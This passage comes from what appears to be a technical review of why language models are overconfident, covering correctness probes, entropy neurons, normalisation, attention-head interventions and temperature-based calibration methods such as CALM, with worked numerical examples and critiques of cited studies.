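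The researchers checked whether simpler measurements could explain the improvement. They fitted ten other signals to the same data, including token entropy and answer length, and all had an AUROC below 0.590. However, repeated sampling worked better than the probe. Agreement with one extra sample gave an AUROC of 0.711, and agreement with ten gave 0.842. LLaDA's outputs therefore contained substantial information about correctness, but in the variation between answers rather than in the probability of one answer.

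The probe improved results on only five of the 11 question sets. It had no clear benefit on the other six, and AUROC fell by 0.070 on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Hidden states don't always contain a signal of correctness that a small probe can learn.

### Detecting an error without knowing the answer

Huang and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 correct and 2,000 incorrect answers, all with a confidence of at least 0.95. They tested the probes by five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the AUROC at four layers of Mistral-7B, before preference training and after ten epochs of it.

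| Model | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| After standard DPO | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| After DPO with a margin ceiling | 0.728 | 0.779 | 0.807 | 0.823 |

The paper's main text cites these probes as evidence that the hidden state doesn't retain the correct token. The probes cannot show this, because they were trained only to classify answers as right or wrong. They could still distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers, a result that fits the other probe studies more than it conflicts with them.

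The probes compare favourably with the output, but the comparison is imperfect because the output measures were tested separately, on 500 correct answers and 500 errors in this confidence range. The best of these measures was the entropy of the final distribution, with an AUROC of 0.686 in post-trained Mistral-7B. The paper also doesn't specify which model made the 2,000 errors. On the 22,267 factual questions, the true base model made 97 such errors and the model just before DPO made 1,615, so at least some of the errors behind the first row must come from another model or another set of questions.

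Correctness was easiest to read at layer 31 in all three rows, whereas Cho and colleagues found that layer 23 was best for Mistral-7B. The two studies used different questions and different kinds of answer, so there may be no single best layer. Most of the signal was already present at layer 8. If the probes used the position where the answer begins, the signal appears many layers before any answer does in the layer readouts, and it probably reflects the question, for example how obscure its subject is.

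Huang and colleagues' evidence about the correct token comes from the output head. Among confident errors on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer was outside the top 100 in 35% of cases for Mistral-7B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. On the more familiar facts in TriviaQA, it was among the top five in 46% of cases for Mistral and 56% for Qwen. Resampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced the correct answer only 7.1% and 5.9% of the time. Even where these tests failed to recover the answer, the hidden state could still encode it along directions that barely affect the head's output. A probe trained to predict the correct name would test this more directly.

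A probe can detect an error even if the correct answer is absent. A model asked for the birthplace of an unfamiliar footballer may represent that the footballer's name is unfamiliar, which is enough to predict that its answer will be wrong. A perfect yes-or-no signal provides at most one bit of information, while choosing among 1,000 equally likely towns takes about ten. Detecting the error reveals the correct answer only when there are two options, or when someone supplies the candidates, as Cho and colleagues did, and the probe can score each one.

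Yadav and colleagues tested this difference by adding the probe's direction to LLaDA's hidden states. Moving the states towards "correct" slightly lowered the probability of the answer the model had already given, whether that answer was right or wrong. It did not make the correct answer measurably more likely, and accuracy stayed the same when the model generated new answers under the same change. In a similar experiment on Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues reduced the error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%. The correct answer may be easier to elicit on TruthfulQA because when a model has learned a popular misconception, the correction is often in its training data too.

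## Interventions on the final layer, the unembedding matrix and earlier components

Yadav et al. and Cho et al. added a probe's direction to the hidden states to see whether the model's answers would change. The same approach can test which parts of a network set its confidence. Researchers alter one part, leave the rest alone and measure the output probabilities. They have altered final-layer neurons, the normalisation, the unembedding matrix and attention heads in earlier layers.

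These experiments are better evidence about causes than layer readouts or probes, but a change can reduce overconfidence without acting on the component that caused it. For example, halving all the logits lowers a model's confidence no matter what made it too high.

### A neuron that shrinks every logit

The feed-forward network in each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes its activation $n_i$, a single number, from the hidden state and adds $n_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is a fixed vector of output weights. A neuron in the last layer usually raises the logits of some tokens relative to others.

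Some final-layer neurons in GPT-2 have very long output vectors but barely change the differences between logits. According to Stolfo and colleagues, Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed them first. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found them independently and named them entropy neurons, because stronger activations greatly changed the entropy of the output. The length of the vectors suggests that these neurons matter, since weight decay would probably have shrunk the vectors if the neurons did nothing.

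To find entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues compared each output vector *v* with every row $w_t$ of the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{LogitVar}(v) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_t \cdot v}{\|w_t\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

A low variance means that the neuron moves all the logits by roughly the same amount, which hardly changes the probabilities.

A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix shows how a long vector can have so little effect on the logits. It splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the logits respond to it. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 of these directions, the singular values drop sharply around the 755th and stay close to zero. The last dozen or so directions form the effective null space, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into it.

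They still affect the output because they make the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation divides by more and shrinks all the logits by the same factor. If the hidden state has length ℓ without the neuron, and the neuron adds a vector of length *a* at right angles to it, the factor is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (a/\ell)^2}}$$

Suppose the length is 10 without the neuron, and the logits of A, B and C are again 3, 1 and 0.

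| Length added by the neuron | Length of the hidden state | Logits | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 2.1, 0.7, 0 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 1.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 |

A ranks first in every row. The same mechanism can also raise confidence. If other components have already written in the opposite direction within the null space, the neuron cancels part of their contribution, which shortens the hidden state and makes the logits larger.

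### Testing the route through the normalisation

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by replacing a neuron's activation with its average value, $\bar n_i$, which changes the last hidden state to

$$h^{-i} = h + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,v_i$$

They measured the resulting change in loss in two ways. For the total effect, they recomputed the normalisation for the new hidden state. For the direct effect, they kept the normalisation's denominator at its original value. Both measures average the absolute change in loss, so increases and decreases don't cancel out.

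In the example, suppose the neuron adds a length of 10 on this token and nothing on average. Replacing its activation raises the probability of A from 0.73 to 0.84. If A is correct, the loss falls by 0.14. With the denominator held fixed, the logits don't change, so the direct effect is zero.

The experiment used 25,600 tokens of web text to compare six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons. The total and direct effects were about the same for the random neurons, but the total effect was much larger than the direct effect for the entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

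The direct effects are small partly because the researchers selected neurons with a low variance across the logits. The large total effects are more informative because they were not built into the selection in the same way. A comparison across all the final-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small also supports the mechanism. The neurons with the largest share of their output vector in the null space also had the largest share of their effect pass through the normalisation.

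Stolfo and colleagues found the same relationship in LLaMA2 7B, where they defined the null space as the 40 weakest of 4,096 directions. Removing some of these neurons substantially changed the output's entropy but rarely the most likely token. The results were broadly consistent in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

This is strong evidence that the last layer can adjust the logit scale separately for each input, but weaker evidence that the adjustments improve calibration. A neuron that raised the loss on half of all tokens and lowered it equally on the other half would have a large total effect but no net benefit.

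### When lowering confidence pays

The benefit depends on whether the neuron is active on the right tokens. In the example, adding a length of 10 raises the loss by 0.14 if A is correct and lowers it by 0.45 if B is correct. If B is correct whenever A is not, the neuron reduces the average loss only when A is correct less than about 76% of the time.

Stolfo and colleagues studied how one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, affected the loss on individual tokens. They capped its activation at its average value and found that the neuron slightly increased the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly but prevented large losses on confident mistakes. In one passage, GPT-2 wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", as in "mesotherapy". The neuron was active there and reduced the loss.

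They also studied repeated text, which makes language models very confident. They made 100 sequences of 200 tokens, each a 100-token passage of web text repeated once. The loss and the entropy both fell sharply in the second half. Four of the six entropy neurons changed their average activation. Capping neuron 2378 at its first-half average reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

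In these artificial sequences the repetition always continues, so the extra caution usually raises the loss slightly. In ordinary text a repeated phrase can end at any word, and a model that was certain the phrase would continue would have a high loss when it ended. The researchers found similar effects in naturally occurring repetitions.

Capping two of the other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, so these two were making the model more confident rather than less. This would happen if their output partly cancelled what other components had written into the null space.

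The signal that activates neuron 2378 comes from much earlier in the network. Induction heads are attention heads that find the previous occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the three strongest are in layers 5 and 6. Stolfo and colleagues made these heads attend only to the first token of the sequence, which is roughly what they do when there is no repetition. Doing this to one head greatly reduced the neuron's activation during repeated text, and doing it to all three brought the activation close to its level before the repetition.

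A model could therefore become overconfident without any change to the head or the entropy neurons, if earlier layers stopped activating these neurons on doubtful questions. This fits the prompt experiments, in which a different chat template changed confidence without any change to the weights. None of the seven models that Stolfo and colleagues studied is a post-trained version of another, so their results don't show whether post-training has this effect.

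### Neurons that follow word frequency

When a model has little information about the next token, a sensible prediction is the overall frequency of each token in text. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M roughly does this, as its output was closer to the overall frequencies when the output's entropy was higher. They could count the token frequencies because the model's training data are public.

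They then searched the last layer for neurons that control this. They took the logarithm of every token's frequency, subtracted the mean, and treated the result as a direction in the space of logits. After replacing a neuron's activation with its average, they restored the logits' original component along this direction and checked whether the effect on the loss went away. For some neurons, much of the effect disappeared. They call these token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

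A token frequency neuron shifts each logit in proportion to the token's log frequency, rather than rescaling all the logits. Suppose it adds 0.3 times the log frequency to each logit, and that A, B and C make up 0.1%, 1% and 10% of all tokens. Relative to A, the logit of B rises by 0.69 and that of C by 1.38, so the probability of A falls from 0.84 to 0.68. If the frequencies of A and C are swapped, the probability of A rises to 0.93 instead. Unlike a change in temperature, the neuron's effect on confidence depends on which token is most likely, and a large enough shift can change which token that is.

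In Pythia 410M, higher activation of one of these neurons brought the output closer to the overall token frequencies, unexpectedly by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants, so lowering their probability brings the output closer to those frequencies. As with the entropy neurons, lower confidence raised the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly.

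### GPT-2 without its normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide an independent test in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the denominator of each LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a constant, the average standard deviation of the hidden state. They did this one LayerNorm at a time, ending with the one before the unembedding matrix, and trained the model briefly on web text throughout so that it could adapt. As a control, they trained another copy for the same number of steps with every LayerNorm intact.

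In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out as entropy neurons in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues replaced their activations with averages over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. This changed the loss for all three neurons in the original model but had no effect on it in the model without LayerNorm.

This result follows partly from the algebra, because a vector in the null space can hardly change the logits when the denominator is constant. The experiment also rules out any substantial direct effect from the neuron, since such an effect would still have changed the loss.

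The model without LayerNorm was also more overconfident:

| GPT-2 Medium | Entropy | ECE | Loss, OpenWebText | Loss, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.86 | 0.019 | 2.81 | 2.54 |
| Without LayerNorm | 2.53 | 0.034 | 2.76 | 2.64 |

The paper gives the original model's ECE as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct value is probably 0.019. At the best logit scale, average entropy equals average loss. On both sets of text, entropy is above loss for the original model and below loss for the modified one. If the entropies come from similar text, removing the normalisation turned a slightly underconfident model into an overconfident one, a change of direction that the ECE alone would not show.

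Baroni and colleagues consider the rise in overconfidence too large for the loss of the entropy neurons alone to explain. They suggest that the attention and feed-forward blocks also regulate uncertainty less well when their inputs vary more in size. Fine-tuning may have contributed too, because the three neurons had a much weaker effect in the control than in the original model.

The largest model, GPT-2 XL, shows what the normalisation prevents. Without LayerNorm, its average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of 10,000 sequences caused nearly all of the increase. They contained control characters or combinations of characters that were missing from the fine-tuning text, and at some of the tokens that followed, the loss reached five million. With RMSNorm this could not happen, since the normalised hidden state has length √*d* before the gain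 and no logit can be larger in size than

$$\sqrt{d}\,\|\gamma \odot w_t\|$$

LayerNorm gives a similar limit, apart from its learned offset. The output head therefore sets the scale of confidence and also limits it, but in an ordinary model the limit is far too high to keep the model calibrated.

Attention heads also affect the denominator in the final layer normalization. Baroni and colleagues removed each attention head's output from the final hidden state of GPT-2 Small and compared the true change in the correct token's logit with an estimate that kept the denominator fixed. The estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. Some of this discrepancy doesn't matter for confidence, because rescaling can move all the logits up or down together. Still, many components change the denominator, and entropy neurons are an extreme case.

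### Discarding the weakest directions of the matrix

Joshi and colleagues tested the role of the null space by changing the unembedding matrix. They decomposed Phi-2's matrix, discarded the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of its singular values and rebuilt it from the rest. They expected this to worsen calibration if the null space regulates confidence.

Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. ECE changed only slightly, rising in some middle-layer cases and falling in others. The largest gap in any single bin fluctuated more, but that measure is noisy because one bin with few answers can determine it. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the null space has a supporting role and that calibration depends on much more than the final projection.

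This looks like a conflict with Stolfo and colleagues, who also found entropy neurons in Phi-2. However, the truncation leaves their mechanism in place. Write the hidden state as $h = h_1 + h_0$, where $h_0$ is the part in the discarded directions. With RMSNorm and the gain folded into the matrix, the logits are

$$z = \frac{W_U h_1 + W_U h_0}{\sqrt{(\|h_1\|^2 + \|h_0\|^2)/d}}$$

LayerNorm, which Phi-2 uses, works the same way apart from centring and the offset. Truncation sets $W_U h_0$ to zero, but this term was already nearly zero. Entropy neurons act through $\|h_0\|^2$ in the denominator, which truncation doesn't change. In the example where the neuron adds a length of 10, the probability of A would be 0.73 both before and after truncation.

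The small changes in ECE are therefore what we would expect if Stolfo and colleagues are right. To test their account, researchers would have to remove $h_0$ from the hidden state before the normalisation, which in the example would raise the probability of A to 0.84. Replacing $h_0$ with its average over many inputs would be a better test, because it would keep the usual logit scale and remove only the adjustments for particular inputs.

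### A calibration direction in Phi-2

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls calibration. Their starting point was the late fall in Phi-2's ECE, which takes place over the last three layers. If $A_i$ is the residual stream after layer *i*, they defined the direction as

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31} \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\|A_i - A_{i-1}\|}$$

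One intervention uses the average direction in which the last three layers move the hidden state. Adding a small positive multiple of this direction to the residual stream while the model answered questions reduced expected calibration error and kept accuracy steady. A direction computed from the humanities questions in MMLU also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA.

The direction is not concentrated in the null space, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign of a mechanism separate from entropy neurons. But there may be a simpler explanation. Adding a vector to the hidden state usually makes it longer, so the normalisation shrinks the logits. If the hidden state had length 10, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to it would lower the probability of A from 0.84 to 0.81, provided the vector had no direct effect on the differences between the logits. On every set of questions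 where the model is overconfident, this would reduce ECE without changing any answers.

The paper's main text doesn't describe a control that adds a random vector of the same length, which would show how much of the improvement comes from length alone. The paper's direction might do more than add length, since it contains whatever the last layers typically add, but a vector that is the same for every question can't indicate which answers are doubtful.

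The method did not work on Mistral-7B or LLaMA-2, although the readouts of both models show a similar fall in ECE in the late layers. This makes a general calibration direction unlikely, at least one that a simple average of layer updates can find. The failure is not evidence against entropy neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues identified separately in each model.

The two studies are compatible on the main point, since entropy neurons in the last layer may cause part of the late correction that Joshi and colleagues found.

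### Attention heads and stated confidence

Two studies from 2026 intervened earlier in the model, on attention heads. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the confidence that models state in their responses. For each mathematics problem, instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B gave their reasoning, an answer and a "yes" or "no" for whether they were confident. Qwen3-4B answered "yes" on 97.5% of the 5,000 test problems.

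The method has two parts. A linear probe at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B estimates the probability *p* that a confident answer is wrong. It reads the hidden states at the six fixed tokens between the answer and the "yes" or "no". The method then rescales the output *z* of each attention head in layers 19 to 22 at the same token:

$$z' = \bigl(1 + (g - 1)\,s\bigr)\,z$$

Each head has its own coefficient *g*, and *s* equals *p* if the probe gives at least 0.5. Otherwise *s* is zero and the network runs unchanged. Li and colleagues trained the coefficients to shift the model's response from "yes" towards "no" on wrong answers while keeping most of the margin for "yes" on correct ones. The model has already answered the problem by this point, so its accuracy can't change.

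Confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The last two columns of the table show how many of the original "yes" responses became "no".

| Model and tokens changed | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 0.219 | 0.665 | | |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, first five tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
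| Gemma 3 4B, unchanged | 0.263 | 0.768 | | |
| Gemma 3 4B, last token | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, first five tokens | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

If about a quarter of Qwen3-4B's answers were wrong, as its ECE suggests, the last-token version flagged two to three wrong answers for each correct one.

The rise in AUROC from 0.665 to 0.911 is the most informative result about the output head. With two options, changing the logit scale never changes AUROC, so correcting the head's scale could not have produced this rise. The unchanged head produced much better confidences when it received a different hidden state. In Qwen3-4B, a large part of the problem with stated confidence therefore arises before the head.

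The experiment shows that layer 18 contains usable evidence of errors and that the later layers make little use of it without the intervention. It doesn't show that the attention heads in layers 19 to 22 cause the overconfidence. The probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and the heads mainly carry its prediction to the output. A program that printed "no" whenever the probe responded would probably achieve something similar without changing the network.

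Li and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that adds a single fixed direction to the hidden states at the probe's layer. The simpler method converted only 0.1% of Qwen3-4B's confident errors. They tried strengths from 1 to 8, and the added vector may have been too small to matter if the hidden states have much larger norms. The result is therefore only weak evidence that attention heads are the right place to intervene.

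Another experiment tested how later layers affect an early correction. Changing the heads at only the first of the six tokens had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. When the researchers also stopped the layers after the probe from attending to the reasoning and the answer, 70.2% of the confident errors became "no". The attention restriction alone converted 1.0%. Later tokens may normally attend to the solution and restore the high confidence. The pattern isn't consistent, though. With the solution visible and the problem hidden, the correction failed at the first token (0.4%) but worked fairly well at the second (53.5%).

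Li and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that also place the source of stated confidence inside the network. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence appears to form close to the answer, before the model writes the confidence down. Zhao and colleagues traced inflated confidence to particular components at late token positions.

These results all concern stated confidence on mathematics problems in a rigid format. The much weaker results for Gemma 3 4B suggest that even in this setting, models differ in how easily a correction at earlier tokens reaches the output.

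### Attention heads and option probabilities

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, switched off attention heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to try to correct the probabilities of multiple-choice options. They sorted a small sample of answers, usually fewer than 50, into groups by correctness and by whether confidence was at least 0.5. For each group, they trained a gate between 0 and 1 on every head, once with pressure to close the gates and once with pressure to keep them open. They considered a head necessary for the group's behaviour if its gate stayed open both times.

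They then combined the heads that support confident errors with those not needed for confident correct answers, ranked them by gate strength and switched off the top six to eight for every question.

For LLaMA-3.1-8B, ECE on MMLU was 0.049 with this method and 0.057 with temperature scaling, which fits one common factor for all the logits. On two medical question sets, ECE was 0.037 and 0.096 with this method, compared with 0.056 and 0.120 with temperature scaling. These gains are only weak evidence that something other than the logit scale was wrong, because they are small and, on MMLU, about the size of the new method's standard deviation across runs (0.009, compared with 0.004 for temperature scaling). The main results omit the unmodified model, so they don't show how much miscalibration there was to correct.

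The comparison of different masks on MMLU raises a more serious doubt:

| Heads switched off in LLaMA-3.1-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that support confident errors | 0.204 | 0.475 |
| The same number chosen at random | 0.211 | 0.433 |
| Only those that interfere with confident correct answers | 0.427 | 0.069 |
| The final selection | 0.612 | 0.049 |

Without the heads that supposedly produce confident errors, the model did no better than guessing and its calibration was far worse. Removing random heads instead had almost the same effect. The model evidently needs the first set of heads to answer at all, and these figures don't link them to overconfidence in particular. Ren and colleagues conclude that it is essential to select a small set of heads carefully. It may also be that the model tolerates the loss of a few heads, and that removing some of them happens to improve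 its calibration slightly.

The researchers also compared the model with and without the final mask on two groups of answers. The mask raised the confidence of correct answers that had been below 0.5, improving ECE by about 0.10 on MMLU. It also lowered the confidence of wrong answers that had been above 0.5, the confident errors that the paper's title refers to, but by a smaller amount.

Even these improvements are hard to interpret, because the unmodified model's confidence determined the groups. Any disturbance that randomly shuffles confidences will tend to lower the average in a group selected for high confidence and raise it in a group selected for low confidence. The right comparison would be to disturb random heads in a way that leaves accuracy intact.

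Li and colleagues' study is therefore the better evidence that part of the cause lies before the output head, but it concerns stated confidence. For option probabilities, Ren and colleagues' results add little to what the prompt experiments showed.

### Exchanging the head between two versions of a model

None of these interventions separates the effect of post-training on the output head from its effect on the rest of the network. Li et al. and Ren et al. did not change the head's weights, and Joshi et al. changed the unembedding matrix within a single model. A more direct test would swap the output heads of a base model and its post-trained version.

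Suppose the average logit margin on a set of questions is 2 for the base model and 4 for the post-trained model. The table shows the margins expected under two simple explanations.

| Hidden state from | Head from | Post-training doubled the head's scale | Post-training changed only the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 2 | 2 |
| Base model | Post-trained model | 4 | 2 |
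| Post-trained model | Base model | 2 | 4 |
| Post-trained model | Post-trained model | 4 | 4 |

Researchers would have to swap the gain and the unembedding matrix together, since either can carry the common factor. In models that use the same matrix for input and output, they would first have to separate the two copies, or the swap would also change the network's input. Post-training may also have adjusted the head and the earlier layers to each other, so a mixed model could lose accuracy as well as confidence. Researchers would therefore need to measure the accuracy and signed calibration gap of all four combinations, as well as their margins.

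A related experiment would freeze the head during post-training. If the model still became just as overconfident, changes to the head would not be necessary for the effect. The head might still contribute in ordinary post-training, because freezing it could lead earlier layers to learn a change that the head would otherwise have made.

Entropy neurons need a separate comparison because they belong to the last layer and not to the head, so exchanging heads would attribute any change in them to the hidden state. Baroni and colleagues trained a control model, GPT-2 Medium, for 500 steps on web text with ordinary next-token prediction. The same three neurons were still identifiable afterward, but replacing their activations had much less effect on the loss. Baroni and colleagues think their training settings are the likely reason. If brief training on plain text can weaken these neurons, post-training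 might too. To find out, researchers could measure the neurons' activations in the base and post-trained versions of a model, using the same questions and the same plain prompt, and check whether the activations still rise when the answer is likely to be wrong.

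## Corrections, and what their success or failure says about the cause

Whether a correction works is evidence about what was wrong with the probabilities. If one temperature calibrates a model on every task, its logit scale was off by a constant factor. If every task needs its own temperature, the error varies with the input. If many wrong answers still have higher confidence than right ones after rescaling, the order of the confidences is wrong too, and changing the temperature can do little to fix it.

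### Fitting a temperature

To fit a temperature, developers take a set of questions with known answers that the model was not trained on. They leave the network unchanged, divide all its logits by a number *T*, and find the *T* that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on these questions. The cross-entropy has a single minimum unless every prediction is right, so Mattei and Loureiro consider even simple bisection a good way to find it.

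In the earlier example with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the expected logit has to match the correct token's mean logit of 2.3. Bisection starts with a range for 1/*T*, here from 0 to 1, and keeps halving it:

| 1/*T* | Expected logit | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.12 | Raise 1/*T* |
| 0.75 | 2.43 | Lower it |
| 0.625 | 2.28 | Raise it |
| 0.6875 | 2.36 | Lower it |

The search closes in on 0.64, a temperature of about 1.56.

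Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which preserves their order. A model that always picks its most likely token therefore gives the same answers at any temperature, so the scaling can't correct a wrong answer.

A model may answer every question in a small calibration set correctly by luck. The fitted temperature then approaches zero and makes the model more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping *T* at or above 1.

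The best temperature also depends on the criterion used to fit it. Clarté and colleagues (2023) choose the temperature that makes average confidence equal accuracy, rather than the one that minimises cross-entropy. In the earlier example of two groups with margins of 1 and 3 and accuracies of 0.88 and 0.90, minimising cross-entropy gives a temperature of 1, while matching the averages gives about 0.73. A fitted temperature therefore does not directly measure an error in the logit scale.

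Success on one task also does not show that the scale was at fault, since the same temperature must work on other questions too. Suppose the model from the probe example, which has a margin of 3 and a confidence of 0.95 on every two-option question, is right on 95% of questions about familiar subjects and 65% of those about obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. A temperature of 2.2 lowers every confidence to 0.80, which matches the overall accuracy, so the ECE drops to zero. But the original scale was right for the familiar subjects, and the fault is that the model has the same margin for both groups. On a new set with only familiar subjects, the same temperature would leave the model underconfident by 0.15.

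### Two recent cases

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. Using 40,000 such questions, they found that the best temperature was 3.3, which lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.80. This is a larger correction than the temperature of 2.5 that largely corrected the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models.

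After the correction, Gemma's confidence separated right from wrong answers well (AUROC 0.88), but its ECE was still 0.09. The researchers had chosen the temperature to minimise ECE, so the remaining error suggests that no single temperature could fully calibrate the model, even on this narrow task. Still, a large part of the overconfidence behaved like a scale error.

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could decide if one variable directly causes another, with published causal graphs as the standard. The researchers saved each model's logits for "Yes" and "No" and rescaled them afterwards. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE and Brier score of Gemma-4-31B. Qwen2.5-72B started with a lower ECE and changed less. AUROC barely changed for either model.

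Rescaling can't change AUROC when there are only two options. In the study, confidence based on the logits was often close to 1 for right and wrong answers alike, and its AUROC averaged only 0.58 across the five large models. Even a perfect temperature would therefore have left these models' confidence a poor guide to which answers to trust.

A model's agreement with itself across five differently worded prompts did better, with an average AUROC of 0.77. The comparison is not quite fair, because agreement was used to judge the majority answer, which was right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for the answer with the higher logit. The advantage was also not statistically significant across the six graphs. Still, it suggests a problem with the ranking of answers that correcting the output head's scale would not fix.

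### A temperature on unfamiliar data

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, compared temperature scaling calibrated on questions resembling the multiple-choice test with temperature scaling calibrated on data from Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset. The table gives the ECE on the test for both, along with results for CALM, their own method.

| Model | Unmodified | Temperature, similar questions | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca | Accuracy, unmodified → CALM |
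|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% → 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% → 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% → 51.6% |

(The paper gives 3,000 test questions for the Alpaca condition and 2,000 for the other. An accuracy of exactly 64.45%, as it reports for CALM, is impossible with 3,000 questions, so both conditions probably used the same 2,000.)

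With similar questions, a single temperature removed 47% to 87% of the calibration error. With Alpaca, it increased the error in two of the four models and removed less than a fifth of it in Mistral-7B. OLMo 2 was the only model in which it worked about equally well in both conditions.

If the head multiplied all logits by a constant factor that was too large, the same temperature would correct the error on both kinds of data. These results therefore count against a constant scale error as the whole explanation, at least in three of the four models. But Alpaca's answers are ordinary text and the test answers are single letters, and the two formats may need different scales. Transferring a temperature between two sets of multiple-choice questions would better test whether the error depends on the subject matter.

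### Calibration by two nested optimisations

CALM tries to solve the transfer problem during training. It gives every token *y* its own temperature $\tau_y$ and its own shift $l_y$:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{z_y}{\tau_y} + l_y\right)$$

The method then solves one optimisation problem inside another, which is why it is called bilevel. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the network weights that minimise cross-entropy for the given temperatures and shifts. The outer problem is to choose the temperatures and shifts that maximise the entropy of the predictions on held-out inputs, which doesn't require the correct answers for those inputs.

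An exact solution would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model. Jin and colleagues instead take a few training steps from the current weights and check how far the loss falls. A large fall means the weights are far from the best ones for the current temperatures. Each update then raises the entropy while also reducing how far the loss can still fall.

CALM lowered the ECE of all four models in the Alpaca condition, but Mistral-7B lost eight points of accuracy. If that model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.60. The selection rule allowed this loss because it selected the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy. Results for Llama and Mistral also varied more between runs than those for the other two models, so their exact figures are less certain.

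The improvement was smaller on open questions. With training on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA, the average calibration error was 0.067 with CALM and 0.085 without it. This error was measured from groups of sampled answers with the same meaning. Most of the gain came from Vicuna and Mistral. The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, although CALM was developed because temperature scaling failed to transfer.

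It is also unclear why CALM works. If training could fit the weights perfectly, they would cancel out any choice of temperatures and shifts. For example, if training doubled a token's logit to match a doubled temperature, the entropy would stay the same. The method can therefore lower confidence only if the weights adjust incompletely, which is plausible because training lasted five epochs and changed the network only through small added matrices.

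In a variant with one common temperature, Mistral's ECE was 0.314, hardly better than the unmodified model's. This may be because a common temperature is too crude a correction, but it is also the easiest correction for changes in the weights to cancel. Since CALM changes many weights at once, its success doesn't show where the original fault was. Its objective also assumes that the model is overconfident, because raising entropy would harm an underconfident model.

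### Temperatures that depend on the input

Variable temperatures predate CALM. Mattei and Loureiro list work by Tian and colleagues (2020), Tomani and colleagues (2022) and Joy and colleagues (2023) in which a neural network sets the temperature for each input. Zhang and colleagues (2020) combined several temperatures instead.

In the example with familiar and obscure subjects, a network that recognised obscure subjects could use a temperature of about 1 for the familiar ones and 4.8 for the others. The confidences would then be 0.95 and 0.65, each matching the accuracy for its group, and AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.73 without changing any answers. A single temperature could make confidence match the overall accuracy, but it could not separate the two groups. Entropy neurons do something similar inside the model when they shrink the logits for particular inputs.

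Input-dependent temperatures need a source of information about which inputs are doubtful. Later methods for language models looked for it in the earlier layers.

### Averaging several layers

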